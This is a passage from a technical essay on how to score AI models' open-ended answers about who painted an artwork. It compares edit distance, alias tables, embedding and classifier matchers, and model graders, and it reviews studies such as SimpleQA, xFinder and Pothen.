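Edit similarity does even worse with surnames, and its highest score in the table is for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.71, just loose enough to accept "Raffael" for Raphael, also accepts Manet for Monet and Serov for Perov, which both score 0.80, although all four are different painters on Fu and colleagues' list. The same threshold accepts the German transliteration "Schischkin" for "Shishkin" (0.80) but rejects the French "Chichkine" (0.67) and the Polish "Szyszkin" (0.63).

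Edit distance is still useful with a much stricter threshold. At 0.9, the rule allows one wrong letter in ten, which is enough for typos and damaged labels. The garbled "JoaquãN Sorolla" scores 0.93 against the correct name, and "Lucas Cranach The Elde", which is missing its last letter in one of Fu and colleagues' tables, scores 0.95. The rule still separates Manet from Monet, because they differ in one letter out of five. It also rejects the misspelling "Monnet" for the same reason, but that seems acceptable.

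The program can also compare the answer with all 128 names and take the closest. If it also has a list of surnames, "Manet" then matches Manet exactly and no longer counts as Monet. This solves the problem for painters on the list, but a model can name someone who isn't on it. "Hans Holbein the Elder" would be matched to his son, Hans Holbein the Younger, because that is the closest name available.

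On general questions, matching by wording often rejects answers that people consider correct but rarely accepts wrong ones, according to *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns of errors in both directions and gives the FBI as an example of a name that takes many forms. The second view seems more accurate for painters, at least when a program accepts partial matches, because so many painters share part of a name.

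### One identifier for many names

Comparing the letters in "Domenikos Theotokopoulos" and "El Greco" cannot show that they name the same artist, so someone has to supply that fact. Libraries and museums keep authority files for this purpose, which list every known name for a person under one identifier.

The obvious choice for artists is Getty's Union List of Artist Names (ULAN). It held 525,315 records and 1,483,920 names as of August 2024, according to Getty's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Getty calls the link between names in the same record an equivalence relationship. One name is marked as preferred, but only for default display, and all the names should work equally well in a search. For example, Hiroshige's record, number 500019641, includes "Ando Hiroshige", "Ichiryusai" and "Tokutaro". Other databases can link to a record because its number is part of its web address, according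 to Getty's *Data & Services* page.

In Wikidata, the free database connected with Wikipedia, a person's entry has a label and a list of "also known as" names in many languages. The property *Union List of Artist Names ID (P245)* holds the matching ULAN number, so a researcher can start from either database and collect the names in both.

With such a table, the program stops comparing the answer with the reference directly:

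1. It cleans up the extracted answer.
2. It looks for that string among all the names of all 128 painters.
3. It notes the identifier of every painter who has that name.
4. If it finds one identifier, it checks whether that is the reference painter's. If it finds several, or none, it sets the answer aside.

"Raffael" and "Raffaello" now match the same identifier as "Raphael". "Manet" matches only Manet. "Raphael Kirchner" matches the illustrator, because the program looks up the whole string, not parts of it. "Follower of Rembrandt" matches no identifier, because Getty bars attribution statements from its name field.

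ULAN was not made for scoring language models, though, and copying its names unchanged can lead a scorer to reject correct answers. Getty tells its editors not to enter a surname alone, with rare exceptions for very famous artists. A scorer whose alias list followed this rule consistently would reject "Monet", which may well be the most common correct reply to a picture by Monet.

The researcher therefore has to add surnames and check that each is unique. On Fu and colleagues' list, Kirchner is the only surname that two painters share. It leads to two identifiers, so the program sets it aside. The researcher could instead decide in advance that "Kirchner" always means Ernst Ludwig, as most people would assume. A surname that is unique on the list may still belong to a painter who is not on it. The list has Konstantin Makovsky but not his brother Vladimir, who also painted, so the answer "Makovsky"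 could refer to either brother.

The program must also handle word order. ULAN records "Schischkin, Iwan Iwanowitsch" with the surname first, and Getty does not require the natural order for such variants. The program can swap the parts around the comma to get "Iwan Iwanowitsch Schischkin", but this still won't match "Iwan Schischkin", which leaves out the middle name.

ULAN lists fewer than three names per record on average, and for a modern Western artist two of them are usually the same name in different orders. Famous painters have far more names listed. A test on obscure painters would therefore need more work by hand than a test on Goya, and a model could score lower on the obscure painters partly because their alias lists are shorter.

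Scholarship changes too, and Getty merges records when two turn out to describe the same artist. Anyone who publishes scores should keep the version of the names used to compute them.

### What aliases added in practice

The first careful measurement of this idea came before chatbots. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, started from the question of who runs Apple. Their system answered "Tim Cook", the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook", and exact match counted the answer as wrong. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found. For TriviaQA they used aliases from Wikipedia, which came with the dataset. An answer then counted as correct if it exactly matched any string in the enlarged set:

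EM(s, A) = max over a in A of EM(s, a)

Here s is the system's answer, A is the set of accepted strings, and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

| Dataset | Reference answers with known aliases | Accepted strings per question | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 14.0 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 13.0 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 5.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

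The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities such as people and places. Painters' names are much more like these answers than like SQuAD's, many of which are phrases. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia raised the score from 49.3 to 54.1, while aliases from Freebase raised it only to 51.8.

A higher score proves little by itself because, as Si and colleagues point out, accepting every possible string would give a perfect score. So for each dataset, they read 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right. All 50 were correct on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. In one debatable case, the question asked who sang a song, the model answered "Rufus", and the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist, and the researchers could not agree whether the shorter answer would satisfy somebody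 who asked.

This is strong evidence that aliases seldom cause wrong answers to be accepted. It doesn't show how many correct answers the enlarged lists still missed, because the researchers read only the newly accepted answers.

They found more errors when they used aliases to build training data, by looking for passages that contained an alias of the answer. On SQuAD, 16 of 50 new passages were wrong. The errors took three forms:

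- **The database listed a different thing as an alias.** For a question about which French city a torch relay started in, the answer was Paris, and the list offered "France".
- **The string was right but meant something else in the passage.** "III" is an alias of 3, and the program found it in the name of a plant classification, the APG III system.
- **The question asked for one particular name.** Everton football club has a semi-official nickname, "the people's club". "Everton F. C." refers to the same club but does not answer a question about its nickname.

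The last kind was the most common on SQuAD, with 10 of the 16 errors. It would also affect a question such as "What was Fra Angelico's baptismal name?", but not "Who painted this?", which any of his names would answer. The confusion over "III" would be rare once the program has extracted a name from the end of a reply. The database could still contain errors, but with 128 painters a person can read the whole alias list and remove them.

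Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *CFMatch* when they added Wikidata aliases to both the references and the answers of three language models. On HotpotQA, where names are also common, exact match rose by between 3.1 and 4.4 percentage points. For two of the models, most of the gap between exact match and more tolerant methods remained because their answers contained extra words, which aliases cannot fix. A final line containing only the answer can solve this problem.

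Kamalloo and colleagues had people check the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. They found 493 question-and-answer pairs that exact match had wrongly rejected, among them "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Simple patterns could catch most of these mismatches. On an older dataset that stores its reference answers as regular expressions, the ranking of the systems was mostly the same as under human judgment. Writing 128 patterns by hand, with optional first names and alternative spellings, would perhaps take a day and would cover combinations such as "Iwan Schischkin" that a plain list misses.

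### Can a small model learn which names match?

Instead of writing the aliases down, a researcher can hope that a model already knows them. Text embedding is the cheapest way to try. An embedding model turns a string into a list of numbers, a vector, so that strings with related meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

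The program computes a vector for each of the 128 names and one for the extracted answer, then picks the painter whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the answer's. Unlike edit distance, this method has no fixed set of scores, because each embedding model produces different numbers.

Unlike a string rule, an embedding model may place "Domenikos Theotokopoulos" close to "El Greco" without an alias list, if it has seen enough writing about him. But it also places related things close together. Li and colleagues, in their later *PEDANTS* (2024), found that embedding-based methods gave high scores to "apple" and "pear", "king" and "queen", and "left" and "right". The weakness was most obvious when the answers were short. Monet and Manet look like an especially risky pair, because the names are short and belong to two French painters who knew each other and whom critics constantly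 discuss together.

The nearest label is also always a painter. Even "I cannot tell" has a vector, so the program will assign it to an artist unless it also requires a minimum similarity, which again means choosing a threshold. In Bulian and colleagues' tests, an embedding-based score called BERTScore agreed with people on 70.3% of answer pairs, while plain F1 agreed on 76.0%.

Bulian and colleagues instead trained a classifier on human judgments. They showed people a question, a reference answer and a different candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate conveyed at least the same information without anything misleading. The question is deliberately one-sided, because a candidate may improve on the reference by adding relevant detail. The classifier, BEM, is a version of the BERT language model trained to predict these judgments from the question and the two answers. It was right 89.7%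 of the time, compared with 82.9% for F1, even when F1's threshold was tuned on the training data.

That is a clear improvement, but the training and test questions both came from SQuAD. Li and colleagues tried BEM on 1,688 answers from a dataset about reasoning, and its verdicts differed from human judgments on 702 of them. It accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "planet A" for "planet B". F1 differed on only 51 with a threshold of 0.5, but on 303 with a threshold of 0.3. Bulian and colleagues also found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepted answers with added details, such as a middle name, whether or not the details were true. It could easily accept "Raphael Kirchner" for "Raphael", though they are different artists.

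Li and colleagues designed CFMatch to be smaller and more robust. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, of less than a megabyte. Its inputs are the words of the question and both answers, weighted by rarity, together with F1, precision and recall. In effect, it learns how much overlap to require for different questions. Its successor, PEDANTS, adds the type of question and rules from trivia contests, where judges and contestants have argued for decades over what counts as correct. "Joseph Biden" and "Joe Biden" have an F1 of 0.50, and so do "2021" and "Jan 20, 2021" in Li and colleagues' worked example. PEDANTS is meant to accept the name, because it is a familiar alias, and reject the year, because the question asked for a date. For a person, the answer must contain at least the family name, so "Biden" is enough but "Robinette" is not.

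This is the right distinction for painters, and PEDANTS is fast, scoring 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. But it behaves much like a plain word-overlap rule on words outside its vocabulary. Li and colleagues give the example of "cold" and "chilly", which it cannot connect, so it is unlikely to connect Theotokopoulos with El Greco.

The hardest test in *CFMatch* uses 371 contested answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with experts' final rulings. With aliases added, CFMatch agreed with the experts on 37.7% of them, and the best classifier, a version of BERT trained on the same enlarged data, agreed on 39.9%. Li and colleagues present this as progress over exact match, which had 31.5% without aliases. However, about 68.5% of the answers were correct, so a program that accepted everything would have beaten every method in the comparison. The set is full of disputes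 that confused the show's own judges, and most painters' names are far easier, but the results are still a good reason not to trust a classifier with unusual cases.

The choice of scoring method can also reverse a ranking. On HotpotQA, exact match gave Google's Flan-T5 60.4% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 33.0%, while a BERT classifier put GPT-3.5 slightly ahead, at 83.7% to 82.9%. Flan-T5 gave shorter answers. Li and colleagues find the classifier's ranking more plausible, but they base this on GPT-3.5 being newer rather than on human labels.

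For a fixed list of well-known painters, an alias table seems preferable to any of these classifiers. A researcher can read it, correct it and explain every decision it leads to. It also takes less work to maintain as it grows, because the same few spellings recur throughout a large study, and a researcher who finds "Iwan Schischkin" among the unmatched answers has to add it only once.

The remaining cases are rare spellings, ambiguous surnames and unexpected phrases. Recent studies increasingly leave these decisions to a large language model, with written instructions that resemble a cataloguer's. The grader in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) must accept translations, minor spelling variants and missing accents, and the one in *Return or Revise?* (2026) must reject partial overlaps and entities that are merely related.

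## Can a second language model read the answer reliably?

A language model can handle wording that no list of patterns covers, such as "too loose for Renoir, so Monet", which makes it an obvious candidate for replies that a regular expression or an alias table can't score. People use "model grader" for three different jobs: copying the final answer out of the reply, mapping the answer to a standard label, and judging whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. The table shows each job for a reply that ends "I would give it to Monet and not to Renoir".

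| Job | Grader receives | Grader returns | Left for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | question, reply | "Monet" | look up the alias, compare with the reference |
| Labelling | question, reply, list of 128 painters | "Claude Monet" | compare two identical spellings |
| Judging | question, reply, reference answer | "correct" | count |

An answer that the grader copies from the reply is the easiest to check, because a program can search the reply for it and reject any name that isn't there. A label may be worded differently from anything in the reply, and a verdict can only be checked by reading the reply again. A grader that copies also works without seeing the reference answer, so the right name cannot influence what it finds.

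### Standard labels in music

The question most similar to "who painted this?" is "who composed this?". In *Factual and Musical Evaluation Metrics for Music Language Models*, Lin, Freeman and Thickstun (2025) played recordings to models that take audio as input and asked them about instruments, genre and composer. The models answered in free text, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then followed written rules to convert each answer into labels from a fixed vocabulary.

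The grader could return only terms stated outright in the reply, so it returned no label for "a jazz-like feeling". If the reply described a piece as more like X than Y, the grader returned X. If the reply contained no relevant term, the grader returned an empty string. It also shortened names to their simplest familiar form, so "J.S. Bach" became "Bach".

The shortening rule is probably harmless for a test with ten composers, but it would cause errors with painters. It would give both Kirchners the same name, and it could shorten "Hans Holbein the Elder" to "Holbein", which a program would then credit to his son. A grader that labels painters should choose from the full names on the list, with an option for none of them.

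Lin and colleagues also had to score replies that gave several answers. They used F1, counting labels instead of words. For example, one model described a pop song as "pop/soft rock", and the grader extracted both "pop" and "rock". Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. (The paper swaps the precision and recall in this example, which doesn't change F1.) Under this rule, "Monet or Renoir" would earn two thirds of a point for a Monet, which seems generous for a reply that doesn't answer the question.

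They also ran a control in which the model was given a random recording instead of the right one. On one composer question, a model called LTU-AS scored an F1 of 0.236 with the right recording and 0.242 with a random one, so its score did not reflect the recording's content. A researcher can run a version of this control on paintings by scoring each reply against the reference for a different picture, which needs no new replies from the tested model.

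Lin and colleagues checked some random samples by hand, with two people settling disagreements, but they give no error rate. The study is therefore more useful for writing grading rules than for judging how well a grader follows them.

### What a grading prompt has to settle

*Return or Revise?* prints its whole judging prompt. The grader receives the question, a list of accepted aliases and the candidate answer. It returns one of four verdicts (equivalent, not equivalent, ambiguous or invalid), a confidence value and the alias the answer matched. Asking for the matched alias is a good idea because a program can check that it is on the list.

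That prompt was written for short answers. Replies about paintings also contain rejected candidates, hedges and phrases such as "follower of". An invented prompt for them could look like this:

> Below are a question about a painting, the accepted names of its painter, and a reply. Grade only what the reply states, without using your own knowledge of the painting. Copy the words that give the reply's final answer, or write "none". Accept any listed name, a translation of one, or a small misspelling that is not another painter's name. Accept a surname alone unless the list is marked "surname shared". Reject a relative with the same surname, and "workshop of" or "follower of" the painter. Ignore painters whom the reply rules out. If it prefers one candidate, grade that one. If it names several and prefers none, the grade is "not attempted". Return the copied words, the accepted name they match,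 and one grade: correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The prompt asks the grader to copy words from the reply as well as judge it, so that a program can confirm that the copied words occur there. Researchers could reasonably choose differently on most of the other rules, for example by giving "Monet, or possibly Renoir" no credit. The prompt should specify these choices, because otherwise the grader may score similar answers inconsistently.

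A grader may rarely use a category it is offered. In *Return or Revise?*, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B graded 25,870 first answers and three sets of revised answers to the same questions. It returned "ambiguous" for none of the first answers and two of the revised ones. A person who labelled 960 of the answers was unsure about 14. The models that wrote the answers were told not to hedge, so few answers should have been ambiguous, but two in more than 100,000 verdicts still looks too low.

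### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

The three grades in the invented prompt come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Its grader marks a reply "correct" if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is "incorrect", even if it hedges. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is marked "not attempted". SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers published in 2025, kept the three grades.

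The third grade allows the same two rates that the AI Security Institute looks at, accuracy over all questions and over attempted ones. SimpleQA also combines them in one figure, their harmonic mean. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this is

F = 2C / (N + A)

Suppose two models each name the right painter for 60 of 100 pictures, so both have an accuracy of 60%. The first model names a wrong painter for the other 40, so F = 120/200 = 0.60. The second gives 10 wrong names and declines to answer 30 times, so F = 120/170 = 0.71.

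F still rewards a fair amount of guessing. One more attempt with probability p of being right raises the expected score if 2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A), which simplifies to p > F/2. For the more cautious model, that threshold is about 0.35. A model that assigns Monet and Renoir a probability of 0.5 each would therefore raise its expected score by picking one at random. Anyone who thinks a wrong attribution is worse than a blank should subtract points for wrong names or publish all three counts.

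Studies that reuse such questions don't always distinguish between wrong answers and declining to answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on SimpleQA and two other benchmarks, recording each result as 1 or 0, with no separate value for declining to answer. It found many hard SimpleQA questions that some weaker models got right and some stronger ones missed. This may be partly because stronger models declined to answer where weaker ones guessed, but we can't tell from the binary scores.

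### A thousand replies read by people

Judging a reply depends on first finding the answer in it. Molfese and colleagues carried out the most careful test of that step, although on multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and used four prompts:

- **Plain:** the question and its options, with no required format.
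- **Reasoning:** an instruction to reason first and then finish with "Answer:" and a letter.
- **Format only:** an instruction to reply with "Answer:" and a letter.
- **Examples:** five questions with their answers, followed by the new question.

Four doctoral students then read 1,000 replies, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option the model had chosen. They did not know the right answer or which model had written the reply. They marked 58 replies as having no valid answer. In 23 of these the model contradicted itself or endorsed several options, and 15 had reached the 512-token limit. Half of the 58 came from the reasoning prompt.

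Molfese and colleagues compared these labels with three automatic methods. The first was a list of 18 regular expressions. The second ignored the written reply and took the letter with the highest probability directly after "Answer:", which doesn't work if the model reasons first. The third was xFinder, a family of language models trained to copy out answers, in versions with 8 billion and 500 million parameters.

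They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows kappa multiplied by 100.

| Method | Plain | Reasoning | Format only | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Probability of the letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
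| xFinder, 8 billion | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Between people | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

These numbers are kappa scores, which discount agreement expected by chance, so they are lower than the percentage of replies agreed on. If the four letters are equally common, chance agreement is about 25%, and a kappa of 89.7 means that xFinder and the human readers agreed on roughly 92% of replies. For the regular expressions, 84.3 corresponds to about 88%.

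The trained extractor was hardly better than the patterns when the models gave only a letter in the required format. It did better than the patterns when the models reasoned, but its performance dropped more than the human readers' did. The reasoning prompt asked for the same fixed ending as the format-only prompt, so asking for an ending was not enough to keep the replies readable. However, these were small models with a tight length limit, and they sometimes never reached the ending.

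The extraction method could change whether reasoning seemed to help. With regular expressions, Llama-2 7B scored 37.7% when it reasoned and 43.1% when it gave only a letter. With xFinder, the scores were 43.7% and 43.3%.

### Replies that contradict themselves

Most of xFinder's disagreements with the human readers were over replies in which the readers had found no valid answer but xFinder returned a letter. Molfese and colleagues therefore built a harder test out of such cases. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replace the stated answer in real replies with a different option and leave the reasoning unchanged. One altered reply recommends "a smear" of toothpaste and then cites dentists' advice to use a pea-sized amount. They checked the altered replies by hand and kept 1,000.

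The larger xFinder model marked 1.9% of these replies as having no valid answer, and the smaller one 0.6%. In another 1,000 replies, Gemini had argued for more than one option. The larger model flagged 10.9% of those and the smaller one 0.9%.

The 1.9% figure means that nearly all replies with conflicting answers are missed, but this shifts the score by a few points at most, because such replies made up 2.3% of the ordinary sample and 4.4% with the reasoning prompt. Returning the stated answer also may not be a mistake. If a reply argues for Monet and then ends with "Final answer: Renoir", most scoring rules would count Renoir as the answer, which seems fair when the prompt asked for a final answer.

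The failure on replies with several answers matters more for paintings. A model might naturally write "It could be by Monet or by Renoir" about *La Grenouillère*, and a grader that always returns one name will record an attribution the model never made.

### A grader that answers the question itself

Molfese and colleagues suspected that when xFinder returns an answer that isn't in the reply, it has sometimes solved the question itself. To test this, they replaced the reply with text that gave no answer. Two versions listed all the options with a statement that one of them was right and easy to identify. Another consisted of "The correct option is:" followed by the whole list. In every case xFinder should have reported that there was no valid answer.

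With one of the first two wordings, the larger xFinder model picked an option for 58.9% of the MMLU questions, and 68.2% of its picks were right. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it picked an option 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of its picks were right. Random picks from four options would be right about a quarter of the time, so the larger model was clearly using its own knowledge. Given "The correct option is:" and the list, the smaller model picked an option for 96.9% of the MMLU questions, but only 23.1% of its picks were right, because it was returning a letter simply where one would naturally come next.

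For paintings, the smaller model's mistake would mostly add noise, while the larger model's would raise scores. Suppose the tested model describes a boating spot on the Seine with a small round island, mentions the title *La Grenouillère*, and never names a painter. A grader that can identify the painter from these details could return "Monet", and the reply would count as correct, just as if the tested model had named him. This would happen more often with famous paintings and with models that give long descriptions.

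A text-only grader that receives only "Who painted this?" and the answer "I don't know" can't identify the painting. A grader that also receives the image, the title or a long description might recognise the work and supply the missing name itself. A grader that judges whether the answer is correct could do this without recognising the painting, because the reference answer is in its prompt.

If the grader has to copy exact words from the reply, a program can search the reply for those words and catch any name the grader supplied itself. This check doesn't catch a grader that chooses between two names that are both in the reply. To test for that, a researcher can write a few dozen replies that mention several painters, including the right one, without choosing among them, as Molfese and colleagues did. If the grader picks the right painter more often than the others, it is answering the question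 itself rather than just reading the reply.

### Why other checks look so much better

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o in *LogicSkills*, a benchmark of formal logic, to copy formulas and other answers out of free-form replies and tidy their notation. They report that it was right in 98–99% of cases, based on 100 replies. GPT-4o also checked its own extractions and flagged five. A person then read those five and ten of the rest. In one clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. Another case was a malformed formula that the extractor had copied without repairing.

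That leaves 85 replies that only GPT-4o checked. Finding no error in a random ten is weak evidence, because a sample of ten would contain no error about 6% of the time even if a quarter of the unflagged extractions were wrong. The true error rate is probably much lower than that, but the sample is too small to support a figure as precise as 98–99%.

The remaining three flagged replies were self-contradictory, and the human reviewer judged the extractor's output reasonable given the contradictions. Molfese and colleagues would have counted an answer extracted from such a reply as an error, so some of the gap between the two studies arises because they define errors differently.

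*EuroLLM-22B* offers stronger evidence for model graders, though its graders judged replies rather than copying answers out of them. Three large models each received the question, the reply and the reference answer, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. People labelled 1,200 replies from three tested models on four benchmarks. The correlation between the averaged verdicts and the human labels, multiplied by 100, was between 96.7 and 100 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation for regular expressions ranged from 34.0 to 100. The largest gap was on grade-school arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 57% according to the regular expressions, 92.3% according to the graders and 92% according to the human reader.

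Google's Gemma-3 27B kept to the requested format, so the graders had no advantage over the regular expressions. On three of the four benchmarks, the regular expressions agreed perfectly with the human reader, and on two of those the graders did slightly worse.

All the answers in that comparison were letters or numbers, and two correct ones rarely look different once they are picked out of the response, so names are harder to grade. *Return or Revise?* used questions from three sets of general trivia, with short answers that included many names of people, places and works. The human annotator agreed with the grader on 93.2% of first answers (kappa 0.86) and 91.6% of revised ones (kappa 0.83). For right-or-wrong labels, kappa is close to correlation when both readers accept about the same share of answers, so these figures can be compared with those for letters and numbers, and they are clearly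 lower. The study had only one annotator, who may have been wrong in some of the disputed cases, and it doesn't report results for people's names separately.

The study does show how much depends on the choice of grader. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, received the same prompt and agreed with the first grader on about 96.5% of answers, but accepted 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer. The two graders agreed less on the changes that the study was about. When the first grader found that a revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the second agreed in only about 86% of cases. When it disagreed, this was usually because it had never accepted the original answer. A comparison of two models that name painters has the same weakness, since it depends on the pictures where one model is right and the other wrong.

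The graders in these studies also differ in strength. The larger xFinder is an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, while the graders in *EuroLLM-22B* had between 49 and 235 billion parameters. Current models are stronger and should follow a long grading prompt better. But they also recognise more paintings, so a stronger grader isn't necessarily less likely to fill in a missing name.

Easy replies can hide a grader's mistakes on hard ones. If most replies are "Claude Monet" or "This is by Claude Monet", a grader can agree with people on 98% of replies and still get half of the hard ones wrong. This matters especially when an alias table has already handled the simple replies and the grader receives only the rest. To measure the grader's accuracy on those remaining replies, a researcher has to take the human-checked sample from them.

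## What have studies found when they asked openly who made a work?

Vision-language models have mostly done badly when researchers asked them openly who made a work of art. It is harder to say how badly, because the scores depend on how each study matched names and, even more, on how it treated the answer "unknown".

### The nearest painter, whatever the reply

*Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) tested three models. The researchers asked LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, "Who is the author of this painting?" and gave OpenFlamingo, which has 3 billion, the unfinished sentence "The author of this painting is". CLIP turns images and captions into vectors and doesn't write text, so they added each painter's name to the caption "this painting was made by" and picked the version closest to the picture. In effect,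 this was a closed question with a very long list of options.

The pictures came from WikiArt, from a collection of museum oil paintings called JenAesthetics, and from ArTest, a set of 147 mostly famous works that art historians picked.

| Model | WikiArt (1,077 painters) | JenAesthetics (405 painters) | ArTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 26.4% | 36.2% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA | 0.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| OpenFlamingo | 2.7% | 6.4% | 24.5% |

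The researchers scored the free-text replies by embedding similarity. They used CLIP's text encoder to compare each reply with a sentence for each possible label, and counted the closest label as the model's answer. This works well for a reply such as "romantic" when the label is "romanticism".

A nearest-label rule gives every reply a label, even one that names no painter. LLaVA answered "unknown" for 47.9% of the WikiArt pictures. OpenFlamingo answered "Ernest Hemingway" for 27.3% of them and "Stefan cel Mare", a fifteenth-century prince of Moldavia, for another 21.9%. The published method has no minimum similarity and no exception for such replies, so it would assign each of them to a painter.

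Most of these assignments would be wrong, but a few would be right by luck, and those few matter when accuracy is very low. Suppose the label closest to "unknown" belongs to a painter with 1% of the pictures, and LLaVA gives that reply equally often whoever the painter is. Then 0.479 × 1% ≈ 0.48% of all pictures would count as correct because LLaVA replied "unknown". Its total score on WikiArt was 0.47%. Strafforello and colleagues call this significantly above chance, since a random guess among 1,077 painters is right about 0.09% of the time. A program that always gave the same common painter's name could also beat 0.09%.

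All three models are far behind current ones, so the accuracies are now mainly of historical interest.

### Five facts about a museum object

In *Pothen* (November 2026), a much more careful test, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked for each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. Only 200 of the objects are paintings. The rest are ceramics, metalwork and sculpture, so the recorded creator may be a porcelain factory, or there may be no recorded creator.

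The models had to answer in JSON, a text format with a labelled field for each item, so that a program could read the creator's name directly. Of 6,750 replies, 208 were unusable. More than half came from three Qwen models whose provider's safety filter had intervened, and in another 74, Pixtral-12B returned no readable record. Jiang and colleagues report these counts but exclude the unusable replies from the accuracy figures.

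JSON handles most of the extraction, but the creator field still holds free text. Jiang and colleagues prompted models to mark any uncertain answer with a word such as "possibly" or to write "not sure". For a painting by Adriaen van de Venne, Pixtral-12B wrote "Not sure, possibly a follower of Pieter Saenredam or a similar artist". No alias table can handle an answer like that, so they used a model grader.

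They chose the grader by comparing four candidates with human annotators. Two annotators independently marked the fields of 675 replies as compatible or incompatible with the museum's record, and a third settled their disagreements, which gave 3,187 usable labels. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came closest to these labels, with 89.5% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.787. The other three had kappas between 0.683 and 0.753.

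The grader's instructions for creators cover three situations:

- **The museum lists a maker.** The grader should accept "established aliases" as well as "the correctly identified person, workshop, factory, manufactory, kiln, studio, or attributed group".
- **The museum lists the maker as unknown.** The instructions read "Unknown is correct only when the reference explicitly says unknown or anonymous".
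- **The museum leaves the field blank.** Any uncertain answer earns the point, including "possibly" followed by a name, and a definite answer earns nothing.

Even with the museum's answer in front of them, the two annotators disagreed on about 59 of 557 creator decisions before adjudication, an agreement rate of 89.4%. One answer that is hard to judge came from Pixtral-12B, which gave "Unknown French Workshop" for a pair of American andirons with no recorded maker. The answer leaves the workshop unidentified but gives the wrong country. The grader rejected it, though a person could reasonably have decided either way.

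Three of the paper's authors annotated the replies. None of them specialized in the traditions concerned, and they could see which model had written each reply. They also helped write the grader's instructions. The agreement figures therefore show that the grader applies the team's rules much as the team does. This is useful, but it doesn't show that an art historian would accept the results.

### A good score for naming nobody

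With photographs, the nine models' creator scores ranged from 26.7% for Qwen3-VL-Plus to 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures greatly overstate how often the models could name a maker. The museums name at least one maker for 423 of the 750 objects. They list only an unknown maker for 201 and leave the field blank for 126.

Jiang and colleagues broke the scores down by these groups for two OpenAI models. They also ran both models without the photographs, giving them only the museum's name and the object's title.

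| Model | Input | All 750 | Named maker (423) | Listed as unknown (201) | Blank (126) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Photographs | 36.4% | 15.6% | 48.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Museum and title | 43.7% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Photographs | 39.1% | 13.5% | 63.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Museum and title | 44.1% | 2.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini's 36.4% corresponds to 273 objects, only 66 of which have a named maker. The 15.6% is therefore a better measure of whether the model can tell who made something.

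Removing the photographs raised the overall creator score by 7.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.1 for GPT-5.4-mini. Both models abstained on about 97% of the objects, which was correct for nearly all the anonymous ones but wrong for nearly all the rest. Their scores on objects with a named maker, 1.2% and 2.4%, are slightly inflated because three of those objects also list "unknown" as an acceptable answer, and both models earned points for abstaining on them. Excluding those three, GPT-4.1-mini correctly named 2 makers and GPT-5.4-mini correctly named 7.

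A program that ignored its input and always wrote "unknown" would be marked correct on the 201 objects listed as unknown, the 126 blanks and those three exceptions. That is 330 of 750, or 44.0%, higher than any of the nine models scored with the photographs.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the overall creator score hides the results for named makers. It can also rank models in the wrong order. With photographs, GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than GPT-4.1-mini overall but gets fewer named makers right, 57 against 66. The gap is small, but someone choosing a model to attribute works would want the comparison on named makers.

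The overall score varies with the kind of object for the same reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 71.5% on creators from the ancient Mediterranean and 14.7% on creators from the Americas. Few makers of ancient objects left a name, so "unknown" is usually the right answer for them. The model probably doesn't know ancient potters better than American silversmiths.

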